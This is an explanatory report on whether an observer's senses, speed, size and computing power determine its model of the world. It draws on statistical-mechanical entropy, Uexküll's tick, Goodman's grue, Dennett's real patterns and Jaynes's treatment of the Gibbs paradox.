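# How an Observer's Senses, Speed, Size and Computing Power Shape Its Model of the World

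## What it means for a map of the world to depend on the observer

An observer, in this report, is any system, living or not, that takes in signals and uses them to predict its surroundings or act on them. It need not be conscious. Every observer works with a simplified model of its surroundings, and what the model keeps depends on which signals reach the observer, how fast it responds, how large it is and how much it can compute. Philosophers, physicists, biologists and computer scientists have asked which parts of the familiar picture of the world, such as objects, space, temperature and a present moment, any observer would arrive at, and which parts are particular to observers built like human beings.

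### One gas, three observers

A one-litre box of air at room temperature holds roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules. When a person reads a pressure gauge on its wall, the needle stays still because so many molecules strike the gauge at every instant that the variations in their impacts average out. For this person, the gas has a pressure, a temperature and a volume, and a simple law relates the three.

A bacterium drifts in the same box. It is about a thousandth of a millimetre long, so small that the impacts of gas molecules on its two sides never quite balance, and the gas jostles it. Its receptors respond to only a few kinds of molecule, and only on contact. It registers nothing that corresponds to the steady pressure of the whole box.

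The third observer is an imaginary being that tracks the position and velocity of every molecule. It could calculate the pressure but doesn't need it.

The vocabulary for comparing the three comes from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains large-scale behaviour using microscopic laws and assumptions about probability. The field has no generally accepted formalism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023), but a few terms are widely shared. A microstate is a complete description of a system at its finest level, which for the air means the position and velocity of every molecule. A coarse-graining is a rule that sorts microstates into groups, called macrostates, and treats all the microstates in a group as the same. The gauge imposes one such rule by grouping all the microstates that push the needle to the same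 mark. A variable is a quantity that an observer's model tracks, such as pressure.

Entropy measures how many microstates a macrostate contains. Boltzmann's formula is S = k ln W, where W is the number of microstates and k is a constant of nature. For example, if we ignore velocities and record only which half of a box each molecule occupies, a gas of four molecules has 2⁴ = 16 microstates. In one of these microstates, molecules A and B are on the left, and C and D are on the right. The person has an instrument that counts the molecules on the left. The bacterium has a receptor that fits only molecule A and registers which side A is on.

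| Observer | What it registers | Microstates that fit | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Two molecules on the left | 6 | k ln 6 ≈ 1.79k |
| Bacterium | A is on the left | 8 | k ln 8 ≈ 2.08k |
| Both, sharing readings | Two on the left, one of them A | 3 | k ln 3 ≈ 1.10k |
| Imagined being | A and B left, C and D right | 1 | k ln 1 = 0 |

The molecules are in the same places in every row.

Information theory has its own entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is. Claude Shannon's formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. When all W microstates are equally likely, Shannon's formula with natural logarithms gives ln W, which is Boltzmann's result without the constant.

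Šafránek, Aguirre and colleagues (2020), in *A brief introduction to observational entropy*, combine the two in one expression, S = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/Vᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of finding the system in macrostate i and Vᵢ is the number of microstates in it. The expression splits into a Shannon part, which measures the uncertainty about which macrostate the observer will find, and an averaged Boltzmann part, which measures the uncertainty that will remain after that. If all sixteen arrangements of the four molecules are equally likely, then before the person looks the Shannon part is 1.408 and the Boltzmann part is 1.365, for a total of 2.773, or ln 16. Once the person finds that the count is two, only ln 6 is left. Šafránek and colleagues also prove that a further measurement can never raise this entropy, which is why the shared readings in the table do better than either reading alone.

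The idea that entropy depends on what an observer can measure has been traced to John von Neumann, who was dissatisfied with a definition of entropy suited to an observer "who can carry out all measurements that are possible in principle". For such an observer, a fully specified gas has no entropy. Other observers have to choose which macroscopic variables to measure or control, and *First and Second Law of Quantum Thermodynamics* (2020) quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes on the need to make that choice at the outset. Whether the choice makes entropy subjective has long been disputed.

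### Korzybski's map

Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who settled in the United States after the First World War, is the source of the usual name for the gap between a description and the thing it describes, the map–territory distinction. On 28 December 1931 he presented *A Non-Aristotelian System and Its Necessity for Rigour in Mathematics and Physics* to the American Mathematical Society in New Orleans. His example was a map that shows three cities in the order Dresden, Paris, Warsaw, when they actually lie in the order Paris, Dresden, Warsaw. Anyone who travelled by that map would go astray. Korzybski drew four propositions from this example. The third is the famous "A map is not the territory." The first is that a map's structure, meaning the relations and order it shows, may or may not be similar to the territory's.

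In *Science and Sanity* (1933), Korzybski wrote that a map is not the territory, but that a correct one "has a similar structure to the territory, which accounts for its usefulness". Later popularisers dropped the second half. A map historian's essay, *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, on the site Mapping as Process, traces the omission to S. I. Hayakawa's 1939 version, which kept the warning that maps are not territories but left out why some maps work. Without that explanation, the slogan sounds as though all maps were equally unlike the world. In what follows, a map is any representation, in a brain, a book or a machine, and the territory is the world it represents.

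Korzybski's fourth proposition draws on an idea from the philosopher Josiah Royce, who imagined a perfect map of England drawn on English ground. The map would have to include itself, and so would the map within it, without end. The imagined being faces a similar regress if it is inside the box. Its records are made of matter, so a complete description of the box's contents would have to include them. An observer that is part of the world it describes therefore has to leave something out of its description.

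### Uexküll's tick

In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), the Estonian-German biologist Jakob von Uexküll described what animals leave out of their picture of the world. He used the term *Umwelt*, German for "environment", for the combination of an animal's perception world, which is everything it perceives, and its effect world, which is everything it does. In an older English translation, *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, he invites the reader to imagine a soap bubble around each creature in a meadow. When the reader steps inside one, many of the meadow's features vanish and others enter into new relations.

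His main example is the female tick. She has no eyes, but her skin is sensitive to light, and this guides her up to the tip of a twig. She waits there until she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off, and then she lets go. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless spot, bores in and fills herself with blood. If it is cold, she has missed and climbs up again. Experimenters offered ticks artificial membranes with other fluids behind them, and the ticks drank whatever was at the right temperature. After her one meal, the tick drops to the ground, lays her eggs and dies.

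A mammal affects its surroundings in hundreds of ways, but the tick's behaviour depends on only three: an odour, the touch of hair, and warmth. In the terms used for the gas, her senses put a dog, a deer and a warm membrane into one macrostate. Uexküll thought that having so few cues was an advantage because it lets an animal act with more certainty.

Uexküll also used the tick to argue that an animal is a subject who operates its organs as an engineer operates a machine, and he scorned the physiologists who saw only a chain of reflexes. The tick responds to butyric acid and warmth whichever view is right, so the idea of an Umwelt can also be applied to a thermostat or a neural network, though Uexküll would hardly have accepted this.

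### What varies between observers

The person, the bacterium and the tick differ in several respects. One is the sensory channel, the route by which differences in the world become differences inside the observer. Channels have a resolution as well as a range. Uexküll describes Ernst Heinrich Weber's experiment with the two points of a compass. A person feels two separate points when they are more than a centimetre apart on the nape of the neck. As the experimenter moves them down the back at the same spacing, they seem to draw together until the person feels them in one place. Human skin therefore coarse-grains the body's surface, more in some places than in others.

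Observers also differ in time scale, the shortest interval in which they can tell events apart and respond to them. Uexküll put this interval at one-eighteenth of a second for humans. In that time an air molecule at room temperature collides with others several hundred million times, so no person could follow the collisions even with eyes sharp enough to see them.

Physical size determines what an observer can touch and how far its measurements reach. Šafránek and colleagues analyse observers who can measure only part of a system. Suppose two halves of a box share a fixed amount of energy. An observer who measures both halves learns that any energy one half gains, the other loses. If two observers each measure only one half and a third party adds their uncertainties, the total is too high because it counts the uncertainty they share twice. The link between the halves is a real regularity,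 but an observer confined to one half cannot detect it.

The computational budget is the memory and number of processing steps available to an observer for a prediction. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026), a preprint from a research group at ByteDance, gives a reason why a limited budget forces coarse-graining. To learn that one thing follows another, an observer must meet the same situation more than once, and raw sensory input almost never repeats. Li estimates the chance of a repeat among T observations as 1 − exp(−T²/2N), where N is the number of possible inputs. For an eye with only 100 black-or-white pixels, N is about 10³⁰, and after a billion glances the chance that any image has repeated is still below one in a trillion. If the observer sorts the images into a thousand kinds, repeats become constant. The formula exaggerates how rare exact repeats are because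 it treats all inputs as equally likely, which is false of any real eye, but real scenes still vary too much for learning to rely on exact repeats.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The world depends on the observer" can mean at least three things:

1. Different observers use different maps.
2. Different observers treat different regularities as basic, as the starting points from which they explain the rest.
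3. No map is better than another.

The four-molecule gas shows that maps differ, and also that some are better than others. Together, the person and the bacterium can tell apart every pair of arrangements that the person alone can, and others besides. Their shared readings let them predict anything the person can predict from the count, so their map is better for prediction. Korzybski's misordered map is simply wrong, and would lead travellers to the wrong city whether their eyesight was good or bad.

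A weaker form of the third claim holds. Some maps are better than others for a given purpose, but some pairs have no overall ranking, and the richest map is not always the best one to have. Neither the person's count nor the bacterium's receptor reading is finer than the other, because each separates arrangements that the other lumps together. Which is better depends on the question. In a 1933 passage transcribed by Mapping as Process, the mathematician Eric Temple Bell noted that one territory has road maps, geological maps and sociological maps, each useless for the others' purposes. In quantum physics, some pairs of measurements cannot even be combined into a single finer one, as Šafránek and colleagues explain. A richer map can also take more resources to use, so a tick with a zoologist's map of mammals would know more but might well feed less often.

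The claim about basic regularities is harder to judge, and showing that maps differ does not settle it. A colour-blind person and a person with full colour vision sort a bowl of fruit differently, but both track fruit. The gas example seems to support the claim better, because the person takes the law of pressure, volume and temperature as a starting point, while the imagined being would derive it from collisions, if it noticed the law at all. Whether real observers ever differ that much is an empirical question.

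### The convergence claim and its denial

According to the convergence claim, different kinds of mind facing the same world will arrive at much the same variables, because the regularities are there to be found and an observer that misses them will predict badly. The opposing view is that the world holds more regularities than any one observer can use. Which ones an observer uses depends on its senses, speed, size and computing power, so two minds of different build could both predict well with variables that hardly overlap. Intermediate positions are possible, for instance that all minds would find solid objects but few would find colours. "Much the same" also needs a precise meaning, and one possible definition uses causal states, which are sets of past histories that all give the same forecast of the future.

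Li argues that all observers with finite memory, computing power and energy must converge on representing a complex world with discrete concepts that they can combine. This convergence is only in the form of the concepts, so two minds could still have none in common. Li's definition allows this, because it counts two observations as the same when a given bounded agent cannot tell their causal roles apart. Uexküll, by contrast, called it an illusion that other animals deal with things in the same space and time as humans do. Yet his account of the tick relies on butyric acid, mammals and temperature, which all belong to a human map of the world, and that map explains why the tick drinks from a membrane.

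Several kinds of evidence bear on the dispute. Philosophical argument can establish what a position implies and whether the idea of a wholly alien map is coherent, but not how any actual animal divides up its world. With formal theory, researchers can prove that observers who meet certain conditions must share variables, or construct two observers that predict equally well but have no variables in common. They must then find out whether real observers meet the conditions.

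Experiments that alter the senses of an animal or a person come closest to isolating a cause, because the rest of the nervous system starts out the same. For the same reason, we can learn little from them about minds with a different history. Comparisons between species cover a much wider range of speeds and sizes, but species differ in many ways at once, and common descent may explain their similarities. When a machine is trained on a simulated world, the experimenter knows the true laws and can compare them with the machine's representations, the internal patterns it uses to encode things. However, such worlds are simple, and success in them may not carry over to richer ones. Large AI models have learned from far richer material, but people produced most of it. A model whose concepts resemble human ones may have learned them from us, so a lasting difference would be more informative than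 a match.

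## Philosophers' arguments about whether other minds would divide the world differently

Philosophers have mostly approached the convergence claim by inventing a mind or a language and asking whether it makes sense. Nelson Goodman and Hilary Putnam used such inventions to argue that the world does not come already divided into kinds and objects, while David Lewis and Theodore Sider argued that it does. Daniel Dennett took a middle position, that several divisions can be real at once, and James Ladyman and Don Ross later used his idea as the basis for a general account of what exists.

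### Goodman's grue

Goodman introduced the word "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954). On the definition that Chart (1997), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, gives, a thing is grue if it is green and someone first observed it before 1 January 2000, or if it is blue and nobody observed it until that date or later. The year 2000 has gone, so read 2100 instead. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green, and every one of them is also grue. But people who expect all emeralds to be grue expect the stones that miners first see in 2100 to be blue. Goodman's argument then goes:

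1. The emeralds observed so far fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well.
2. No rule of logic favours one generalisation over the other.
3. So whatever makes it right to expect green comes from somewhere other than the evidence and logic.

Goodman's own answer was that "green" is entrenched because people have used it in many past predictions and have never used "grue". On this view, a community that had used "grue" instead could reason as well as we do and expect blue emeralds in 2100.

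The natural objection, which Speaks (2006) lists in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, is that "grue" mentions a date. Goodman's answer uses a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue and first observed before 2100, or green and not observed until later. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if first observed before 2100, otherwise bleen", so for that speaker "green" is the word that mentions a date.

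The argument establishes its third step, but it doesn't supply two equally good maps. When miners dig up an emerald in 2100, one of the two communities will be wrong about it. For neither ever to be wrong, the people who use "grue" and "bleen" would have to expect the new stones to be bleen. They would then agree with us about every stone and differ from us only in vocabulary.

That vocabulary would also require more information to use. After 2100, a green emerald from an old collection is grue and a newly mined one is bleen, though both send the same light to the eye. An observer that sorts by grue needs colour vision and a record of when someone first saw each stone. This is a reason to expect animals with simple eyes to track green, but it doesn't refute a sceptic, who can redefine "the same light" in the style of grue.

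### Counting the objects in a small world

Putnam's best-known example, from *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987), is a world that contains only three individuals. He imagined two people counting its objects. One, named after the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, counts the individuals. The other, a "Polish logician", accepts a theory of parts and wholes on which any two things have a sum that is also an object.

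| Who counts | What counts as an object | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Carnap | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 3 |
| Polish logician | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₁+x₂, x₁+x₃, x₂+x₃, x₁+x₂+x₃ | 7 |

The logician counts 2ⁿ − 1 objects in a world of n individuals, and so would count fifteen in the previous section's gas of four molecules. Putnam argued that each count is correct in its own vocabulary and that nothing in the small world makes one vocabulary the right one. He concluded that there is no fact about how many objects exist until someone has chosen what to call an object. He named this view conceptual relativity.

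Carnap and the logician, however, can translate everything they say into each other's terms. Where the logician says that the object x₁+x₂ weighs two grams, Carnap says that x₁ and x₂ together weigh two grams. The person and the bacterium in the gas can't do this, because a count of the molecules on the left can't be translated into the location of molecule A. Putnam's example therefore shows two vocabularies for the same information, rather than two minds that lack each other's concepts. It does bear on whether "object" is a basic category, but that argument depends entirely on the premise that no vocabulary is the right one.

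### Lewis and Sider on nature's joints

The third reply on Speaks's list is that grue is an unnatural property. Lewis gave this idea its standard form in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, he held that for any set of actual and possible things there is a property, namely belonging to that set. Properties in this sense are too numerous to explain why things resemble each other. Ten objects form 1,024 sets, and any two of the objects are both in exactly 256 of them, so by that measure an electron has as much in common with a spoon as with another electron.

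Lewis took it as obvious that the two electrons really are more alike, and inferred that some properties must be privileged. He called these properties natural. In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne give the example that Lewis would count being negatively charged as much more natural than being "either negatively charged or part of a spoon".

The arithmetic shows only that some properties are privileged if resemblance is objective, so an opponent can accept it and deny that any resemblance is objective. On the sceptical picture in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, people who rank properties by naturalness project their own concerns and purposes onto the world. Lewis also relied on naturalness in his accounts of counterfactuals and reference, and his case for it is stronger if neither can be explained without it. Eddon and Meacham, in *No Work For a Theory of Universals*,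 try to rebuild his accounts without perfectly natural properties.

Sider extends the claim from properties to the rest of language, including "there is", "or" and "not". Sider (2013) says in *Symposia on Writing the Book of the World* that some concepts "carve at the joints", and that a complete description in those concepts gives reality's fundamental structure. A description in grue-like words could be true, and even equivalent to that one in a sense, but it would still be deficient because its structure would not match the world's. If "there is" has a joint-carving sense, the two people counting objects in Putnam's example do have something to disagree about.

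Sider proposes to find nature's joints by looking for the set of concepts, and the theory stated in them, that together predict as much of the data as possible with simple and powerful laws. The philosopher Cian Dorr challenged him with "mass*", the seventeenth root of mass. A proton has about 1,836 times the mass of an electron but only about 1.56 times the mass*. Newton's second law, F = ma, becomes F = (m*)¹⁷a when written with mass*, so mass gives the simpler law.

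But a mind with a different arithmetic could define a new kind of multiplication that makes the law for mass* look short again. Sider can answer that the new multiplication is grue-like, since he applies joint-carving to logical vocabulary as well as predicates. This answer is consistent, but it will persuade only someone who already believes that the world has joints.

Even if Sider is right, the convergence claim doesn't follow. He says that some ordinary words don't match the joints. "Europe" names a region of the planet, but people chose that region for historical and political reasons, and other regions would have served as well. He also thinks causation is arguably absent from the fundamental description. Minds could therefore share a world with real joints and each miss them in a different way. They could also agree on something like causation because it is useful to all of them, even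 if it isn't fundamental.

### Languages without nouns, verbs or adjectives

In *Alien Structure*, Eklund (2024) asks what follows if reality has a structure that no human language can match. Mahant (2025) retells the book's opening story in a review, also titled *Alien Structure*. In the story, an explorer reports on a distant planet whose inhabitants have science as advanced as ours but a language without nouns, verbs or adjectives. When the explorer taught them a human language, they could not believe that reality could contain what our sentences need to be true.

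An unusual grammar is not enough to make a language alien in this sense. Eklund, in *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, takes an example from a story by Jorge Luis Borges, in which "The moon rose above the river" becomes "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". That language gets by on verbs, which we have. An alien language must contain kinds of meaningful expression, or ways of combining them, that every familiar language lacks. Eklund, in *Varieties of Alienness*, gives a short argument that such languages are possible:

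1. Familiar languages use many different kinds of expression, such as names, predicates and quantifiers.
2. It would be something of a miracle if these were all the kinds there could be.
3. So it is plausible that there are possible languages with other kinds, and they may be able to represent aspects of the world that ours cannot.

The second premise is a guess about what would be surprising, and similar surprises have happened. In the 1930s, several mathematicians gave very different definitions of computation that turned out to cover the same functions. Eklund also allows that familiar languages may be able to express every proposition in a coarse-grained sense, in which two sentences express the same proposition if they are true in the same possible situations. If so, speakers of an alien language might make no prediction that we couldn't also state.

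It is hard to give a convincing example of an alien sentence. If Eklund explains one in English, a critic can say that it means the same as a familiar sentence, and if he leaves it in the alien language, the critic can doubt that it means anything. Eklund reasonably replies that this dilemma is no strong argument against alien languages, but it does leave readers with few examples to examine.

Richardson (2026) argues in *How to Speak an Alien Language* that there are no alien languages in Eklund's sense. We can introduce a word F for whatever the aliens refer to with their word, and then stipulate that F also shares whatever structure makes their word a better fit to reality. Richardson concedes that such stipulations may be impossible in practice. He thinks the real difference between us and the aliens would be cognitive. A listener understands a sentence directly by taking in its content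 on hearing it, and indirectly by knowing that it has that meaning. Humans could understand an alien language indirectly, but direct understanding might take mental resources that we lack.

Richardson's definition fits the question about other minds better than Eklund's, because the words a mind can borrow are a poor guide to what it can detect or predict. A person could coin a word for "whatever the bacterium's receptor is registering now" and still not know which side molecule A is on.

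### Dennett's bar codes

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) approached the question of whether beliefs are real through a simpler one about dots. He printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots, all produced by the same program. The program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along each row, to make five black bars. Random noise changed some of the dots. Frame D is almost clean, but in frame F the bars can no longer be seen.

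He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find that description. For one frame, the full list takes 900 bits. One candidate description states the rule for the bars and then the exceptions. Suppose that the rule takes 40 bits and that the noise figure is the share of dots with the wrong colour. Listing each exception by its position takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 is enough to number 900 dots. A more efficient code describes all the exceptions together in about 900 × H bits, where H is Shannon's entropy for the chance that a dot is wrong.

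| Frame | Noise | Bits, listing each exception | Bits, efficient code |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 130 | 113 |
| B | 10% | 940 | 462 |
| A and C | 25% | 2,290 | 770 |
| E | 33% | 3,010 | 863 |
| F | 50% | 4,540 | 940 |

Someone who knew only the first method would find a real pattern only in frame D. With the efficient code, the bars count as a real pattern in every frame except F. Dennett's test uses the best description that exists, so the second column gives the test's result.

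The test allows for patterns that humans never notice. Dennett remarks that if someone wrote out frame B in hexadecimal digits, we could hardly tell it from a random series, though the data would be the same. Creatures with other senses or interests might easily see patterns that we miss. In an example he borrows from the philosopher William Wimsatt, an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants, so for the anteater "ant" would be a mass noun like "water".

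Two observers can also find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones uses the simple bar code and accepts many errors, while Brown has found further order in the noise. Brown makes fewer errors but has to calculate more, so Jones can place more bets and may get just as rich. In a harder case, the two hold rival accounts of what a woman named Ella believes and use them to predict what she will do. Each is sometimes right where the other is wrong, and neither can find any order in the other's successes to learn from. Dennett holds that both patterns could then be real, and that no deeper fact would settle which account gives her actual beliefs.

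A third person who listened to both would do better than either. Suppose each is right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. They will agree on 68 per cent of the questions and be right on 94 per cent of those. So each account misses something that the other captures, as with the shared readings of the gas. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* goes further and points to a technique for building, from a signal alone, a minimal model that predicts as well as any pattern in the signal could, though this might still need more computing power than Jones has.

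### Martians who predict without beliefs

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) takes up an objection from Robert Nozick. It imagines Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict human behaviour particle by particle. They see moving particles where we see brokers and bids, and they can work out days ahead what ink marks will record the closing share prices. They never need to suppose that a human believes or wants anything. Nozick worried that beliefs would then exist only for observers with our limitations.

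Dennett answers by imagining a Martian who watches a broker order 500 shares of General Motors and predicts every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. The broker could have ordered the same shares with countless other movements, and the market would have gone on in the same way. Dennett argues that a Martian who doesn't see this has missed a real pattern.

The Martian could simulate each alternative and get the right result every time, but it would lack the grouping, the one macrostate that contains all the ways of ordering those shares. It would be like the being that tracks every molecule of a gas and has no need for pressure. Dennett can reasonably say that the grouping is there to find, but he hasn't shown that a mind with unlimited computing power would have any use for it.

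Dennett also noticed a flaw in his own story. In one scene, a Martian and a human compete to predict who will arrive at a house after a telephone call. Competing with someone means treating that person as having beliefs and aims. He concludes that the Martians might fail to apply the concept of belief to us but could not lack it, because beings that observe, predict and communicate must apply it to themselves. This is one of the few arguments here for convergence on a particular concept, but it covers only minds that deal with other minds, so it doesn't apply to the tick.

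### What exists at which scale

Ladyman and Ross, in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), turned Dennett's test into a theory of existence. They argued that to exist is to be a real pattern, and that which patterns exist depends on the scale of measurement. On their view, there are no cats at the scale of quantum physics or mountains at the scale of astrophysics. The pressure a person measures in a gas and the jostling a bacterium undergoes in it are each patterns at their own scale, so they are not competing accounts of what the gas is really like. Dennett had earlier illustrated such patterns with the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which shapes appear to travel although no cell moves.

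One objection is that the length of a description depends on who writes it. In frame E the bars pass Dennett's test by only 37 bits, and they would fail if the rule took 80 bits to state instead of 40. Mathematicians have partly answered this objection by showing that the shortest descriptions of the same data in two general-purpose programming languages differ by no more than a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This amount hardly matters for very long records, but for 900 dots it can easily exceed the number of bits saved.

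Ladyman and Ross reply that no actual observer has to do the compressing. A pattern counts if a physically possible computer could use it to predict better than chance, and the laws of physics determine which computers are possible. They also exclude a pattern if other descriptions already track everything it tracks. Pressure therefore exists even in a world that contains only bacteria. This reply answers well the charge that patterns depend on who is looking. But it leaves the choice of language open for small bodies of data, and it admits a great many patterns, because the same record can be split into pattern and noise in endless ways. Someone can also accept their theory without accepting the convergence claim, because if the world holds far more real patterns than any one mind can use, two minds can each track real ones and share very few.

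### From possible minds to actual ones

Thought experiments are a good way to find out which combinations of beliefs and abilities are coherent. For example, someone can sort stones by grue without contradiction, but a Martian who makes bets with humans must have the concept of belief. Thought experiments leave out the resources such minds would need. Dennett stipulates his Martians' powers, but recording a single litre of air at one bit per molecule would take about three billion terabytes. Eklund's argument concerns which languages are possible and doesn't estimate how likely it is that anything will ever speak one.

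Dennett says that, for real creatures, whether a simple, error-prone pattern is better than a complicated, accurate one depends on how quickly the creature can detect it, how dangerous mistakes are and how much calculation the creature can do. In his account, evolution settles this tradeoff as it shapes the sense organs. Philosophers can't work out by reasoning alone which kind of pattern evolution favored in the anteater.

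## Is entropy a property of the gas or of whoever measures it?

The three observers of the four-molecule gas each gave the same arrangement a different entropy, and each was right, but the difference had no practical effect. With a mole of gas, the choice of entropy changes how much work an engineer should expect to get out of a box, and an experiment can check the answer. The American physicist J. Willard Gibbs worked out the standard case in the 1870s.

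### Mixing two gases

A partition divides a box at 300 K into two halves. Half a mole of one gas fills the left half, and half a mole of a different gas fills the right half at the same pressure. When an experimenter removes the partition, each gas spreads through the whole box, while the temperature, pressure and total energy stay the same.

Every molecule now has twice as much room. The box holds N = 6.02 × 10²³ molecules in all, so the number of microstates grows by a factor of 2ᴺ, and Boltzmann's formula gives the rise in entropy:

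ΔS = k ln 2ᴺ = Nk ln 2 = R ln 2 ≈ 5.76 J/K

Here R is the gas constant, 8.314 J/K per mole. The mixing could have yielded at most TΔS of work, or about 1.73 kJ, enough to lift a one-kilogram weight 176 metres. An experimenter who just pulls out the partition gets none of this work.

If both halves hold the same gas, the molecules still move from side to side, but the entropy doesn't rise and no work can be extracted. The Gibbs paradox is that the entropy increase is the same however similar two different gases are, yet is zero if they are identical. Mixing helium and xenon raises the entropy by 5.76 J/K, and so would mixing two gases that differed in a single, barely detectable property.

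Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, gives an explanation that he found in Gibbs's early work. To undo the mixing of two different gases, someone has to bring the molecules that started on the left back to the left, which requires some change outside the box, such as lowering a weight. To undo the mixing of one gas with itself, the experimenter only has to put the partition back, because every quantity they measure then has its old value. The figure therefore jumps from 5.76 to zero because "undo" means something different in the two cases.

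This explanation doesn't use quantum theory, which textbooks often credit with solving the paradox. Dieks (2018), in *The Gibbs Paradox and Particle Individuality*, reports an apparent consensus that the sudden drop isn't mysterious in thermodynamics, since people either can separate two gases or can't. He adds that the paradox still attracts attention in statistical physics.

### Two kinds of argon

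Jaynes then considers an undiscovered difference between gases. Suppose that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which have behaved identically in every experiment so far. The only difference is that A2 dissolves in whifnium, an imaginary element that nobody has discovered yet. If a box happened to hold pure A1 to the left of a partition and pure A2 to the right, physicists who removed the partition today would notice no change and record an entropy increase of zero. Their predictions using that figure would match every measurement they could make.

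A century later, physicists make a piston out of whifnium, which lets A2 through but not A1. They set it beside the partition and take the partition out. A2 spreads to both sides of the piston, so its pressure on the two faces cancels. A1 expands from half the box to the whole and pushes the piston, doing ½RT ln 2 of work, or about 0.86 kJ. A second piston, made of an element that lets only A1 through, draws another 0.86 kJ from the expansion of A2. The total is 1.73 kJ, as the formula for different gases predicts.

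The energy for this work enters the box as heat from the surroundings, whose entropy falls by 5.76 J/K. Two observers, one of whom has never heard of A1 and A2, would keep the following accounts, in J/K:

| Process | Kinds of argon the observer knows | Argon | Surroundings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free mixing | One | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free mixing | Two | +5.76 | 0 | +5.76 |
| Mixing with pistons | One | 0 | −5.76 | −5.76 |
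| Mixing with pistons | Two | +5.76 | −5.76 | 0 |

According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall. To the observer who knows of only one argon, the pistons seem to break this law, because heat turns into work and nothing else appears to change. The better-informed observer sees no violation, but could be misled in the same way if A2 itself came in two kinds. Jaynes concludes that the law should be weakened to the claim that nobody can reliably lower the entropy by manipulating the variables that define it. An apparent violation is then a reason to look for a variable the observer has missed.

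The discovery of isotopes closely resembles this story. About three-quarters of natural chlorine atoms are chlorine-35 and the rest are chlorine-37, which gives a mixing entropy of about 4.7 J/K per mole of atoms. A chemist who never separates the isotopes can leave this entropy out of every calculation and still get the right answers.

Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, had already argued that a physical object has no single entropy. An experimenter can describe a crystal of Rochelle salt by its temperature and pressure, or by its temperature, strain and electric polarisation, and the entropy is a different function for each description. He called entropy "anthropomorphic", a term he credited to the physicist Eugene Wigner. Energy, by contrast, is a property of the microstate and does not depend on what anyone chooses to measure. McGlynn (2025) restates this treatment for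 teachers and students, and writes that it seems largely forgotten.

The argon example supports the view that entropy depends on what an experimenter can control, which is narrower than the dependence on human knowledge that "anthropomorphic" suggests. A physicist who knew about A1 and A2 but had no whifnium could get no work from the mixing. Knowledge helps people build the right piston, but the gas would push a whifnium piston even if someone had fitted it by accident. Jaynes allowed for this view when he wrote that the number of microstates can be read as measuring either the experimenter's ignorance or the experimenter's degree of control.

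### Melting ice and an unseen heater

A common objection to Jaynes is that people's ignorance does not cause ice to melt. A gram of ice takes in 334 J as it melts, and its entropy rises by about 1.2 J/K, regardless of who observes it. Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, quote the philosopher David Albert asking why our ignorance should make milk dissolve in coffee. Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, ask whether heat flowed from cold things to hot ones before humans existed.

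Jaynes did not believe that ignorance makes things happen, which is the view this objection refutes. In his example, the atoms follow the same paths whatever anybody knows. He explained the second law by counting microstates. When a gram of ice melts in a room at 20 °C, the total entropy of the ice and the room rises by about 0.08 J/K, so the number of available microstates grows by a factor of roughly e^(6 × 10²¹). That factor would be large even if nobody were ignorant. It does depend on which microstates we group together as "ice" and "water", and the objection does not refute that part of his view.

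Goldstein and colleagues give a sharper example. A battery-powered heater stands in an isolated room, and an observer doesn't know whether it is on. Suppose that, if it is on, it will release 30 kJ into the room at about 300 K, raising the entropy by about 100 J/K. The observer gives each possibility a probability of one half and calculates the entropy from these beliefs, getting a rise of about 50 J/K plus k ln 2 (about 10⁻²³ J/K) for the uncertainty about the switch. But the real rise is either 0 or about 100 J/K, so the calculation is wrong in both cases.

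The example refutes the idea that entropy is the spread of a person's beliefs. It is a weaker objection to the idea that entropy depends on a choice of variables. Jaynes defines a thermodynamic state by the values of a few quantities that the experimenter measures or controls, so an observer who hasn't looked at the thermometer hasn't yet specified a state.

Goldstein and colleagues prefer Boltzmann's entropy, which counts the microstates that look the same on a large scale as the actual one. They admit that "look the same" leaves room for human choice, but argue that the choice matters less as the number of particles grows. This is true of a gauge's resolution, since halving the spacing of the marks changes the entropy by about k ln 2, which is negligible for a mole of gas. But the effect of choosing different variables can grow with the amount of gas. An observer who starts to distinguish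 A1 from A2 lowers the entropy of a mole of unmixed argon by 5.76 J/K, and that of two moles by twice as much.

### Entropy relative to another physical system

Rovelli (2013), in *Relative information at the foundation of physics*, argues that a system's entropy depends on which of its variables physically affect other systems, and not on the observer's mind. If a gas acts on the outside world only through a thermometer and a piston on a spring, then only its energy, volume and pressure affect that world. All the microstates with the same values of these quantities have the same effect, and their number determines the entropy. On this account, the Sun is hot because of how it affects the Earth, whether or not anyone has chosen to describe it coarsely.

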